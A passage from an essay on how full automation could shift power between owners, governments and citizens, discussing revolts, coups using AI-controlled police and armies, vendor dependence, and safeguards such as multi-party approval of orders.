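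In the model, a larger reward for revolting makes owners more likely to choose repression if repression remains as effective as before. But owners gain less from repression if people can still revolt successfully under it. In the fully automated example, raising the chance of a successful revolt under repression from 5 to 40 percent would raise the highest tax that owners would accept before supporting a coup from 34 to 58 percent. This suggests that people would gain more from ways to organize that a government could not shut down than from more destructive weapons.

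### Who commands the machines

Owners also depend on force. A deed to a data center is worth little if the police will not remove someone who takes the building. An elected government could collect a tax from owners even if none of its voters had jobs, as long as AI police and soldiers obeyed it and not the owners.

Trammell and Patel worry that a ruling elite with a robotic army could suppress revolts without any popular support. This danger would exist even if every machine worked as intended. Human soldiers limit their commanders because some soldiers may refuse orders. If a coup needs twenty commanders, and each is 90 percent likely to cooperate independently of the others, the chance that all twenty cooperate is only about 12 percent. A coup would need only one person if that person could give orders to the whole force through a computer.

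A government may also have legal command of a force without controlling it in practice. For example, it could buy robots but still depend on the seller for their software, repairs and network connection. In September 2022, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his company's Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. He had no legal command of Ukraine's forces, but they depended on a service he controlled. If an automated police force depended on a private company in the same way, the company's owner could stop the force from enforcing a tax on that owner.

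Public ownership of the machines would solve only part of the problem, because a president could use a state-owned force against voters. One safeguard would be to require several independent people or institutions to approve certain orders, such as sending machines against a crowd or a legislature. Another would be to build the machines to refuse orders to stop an election or defy a court. Both safeguards could slow the response to a real attack. They would also fail if one person could change the software, so updates would need approval from several independent people or institutions too.

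A government could also keep people in the police and army after machines could do their jobs more cheaply, because people can refuse an order. But soldiers can also disobey an elected government, as in Germany in 1920, when some started a coup and others declined to defend the government. Human police and soldiers would also provide little protection if the machines could overpower them.

Other countries would put pressure on these safeguards. Von Knebel expects autocracies to be less reluctant to use autonomous weapons, and a democracy facing such a rival might give up slower human approval to keep pace. It could still vary its rules by use, for example by letting machines intercept missiles quickly while requiring several approvals before they act against its own citizens.

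A majority has the best chance of setting these rules while governments still need human soldiers and officials. After that, it could change who commands the machines only with the consent of whoever already commanded them.
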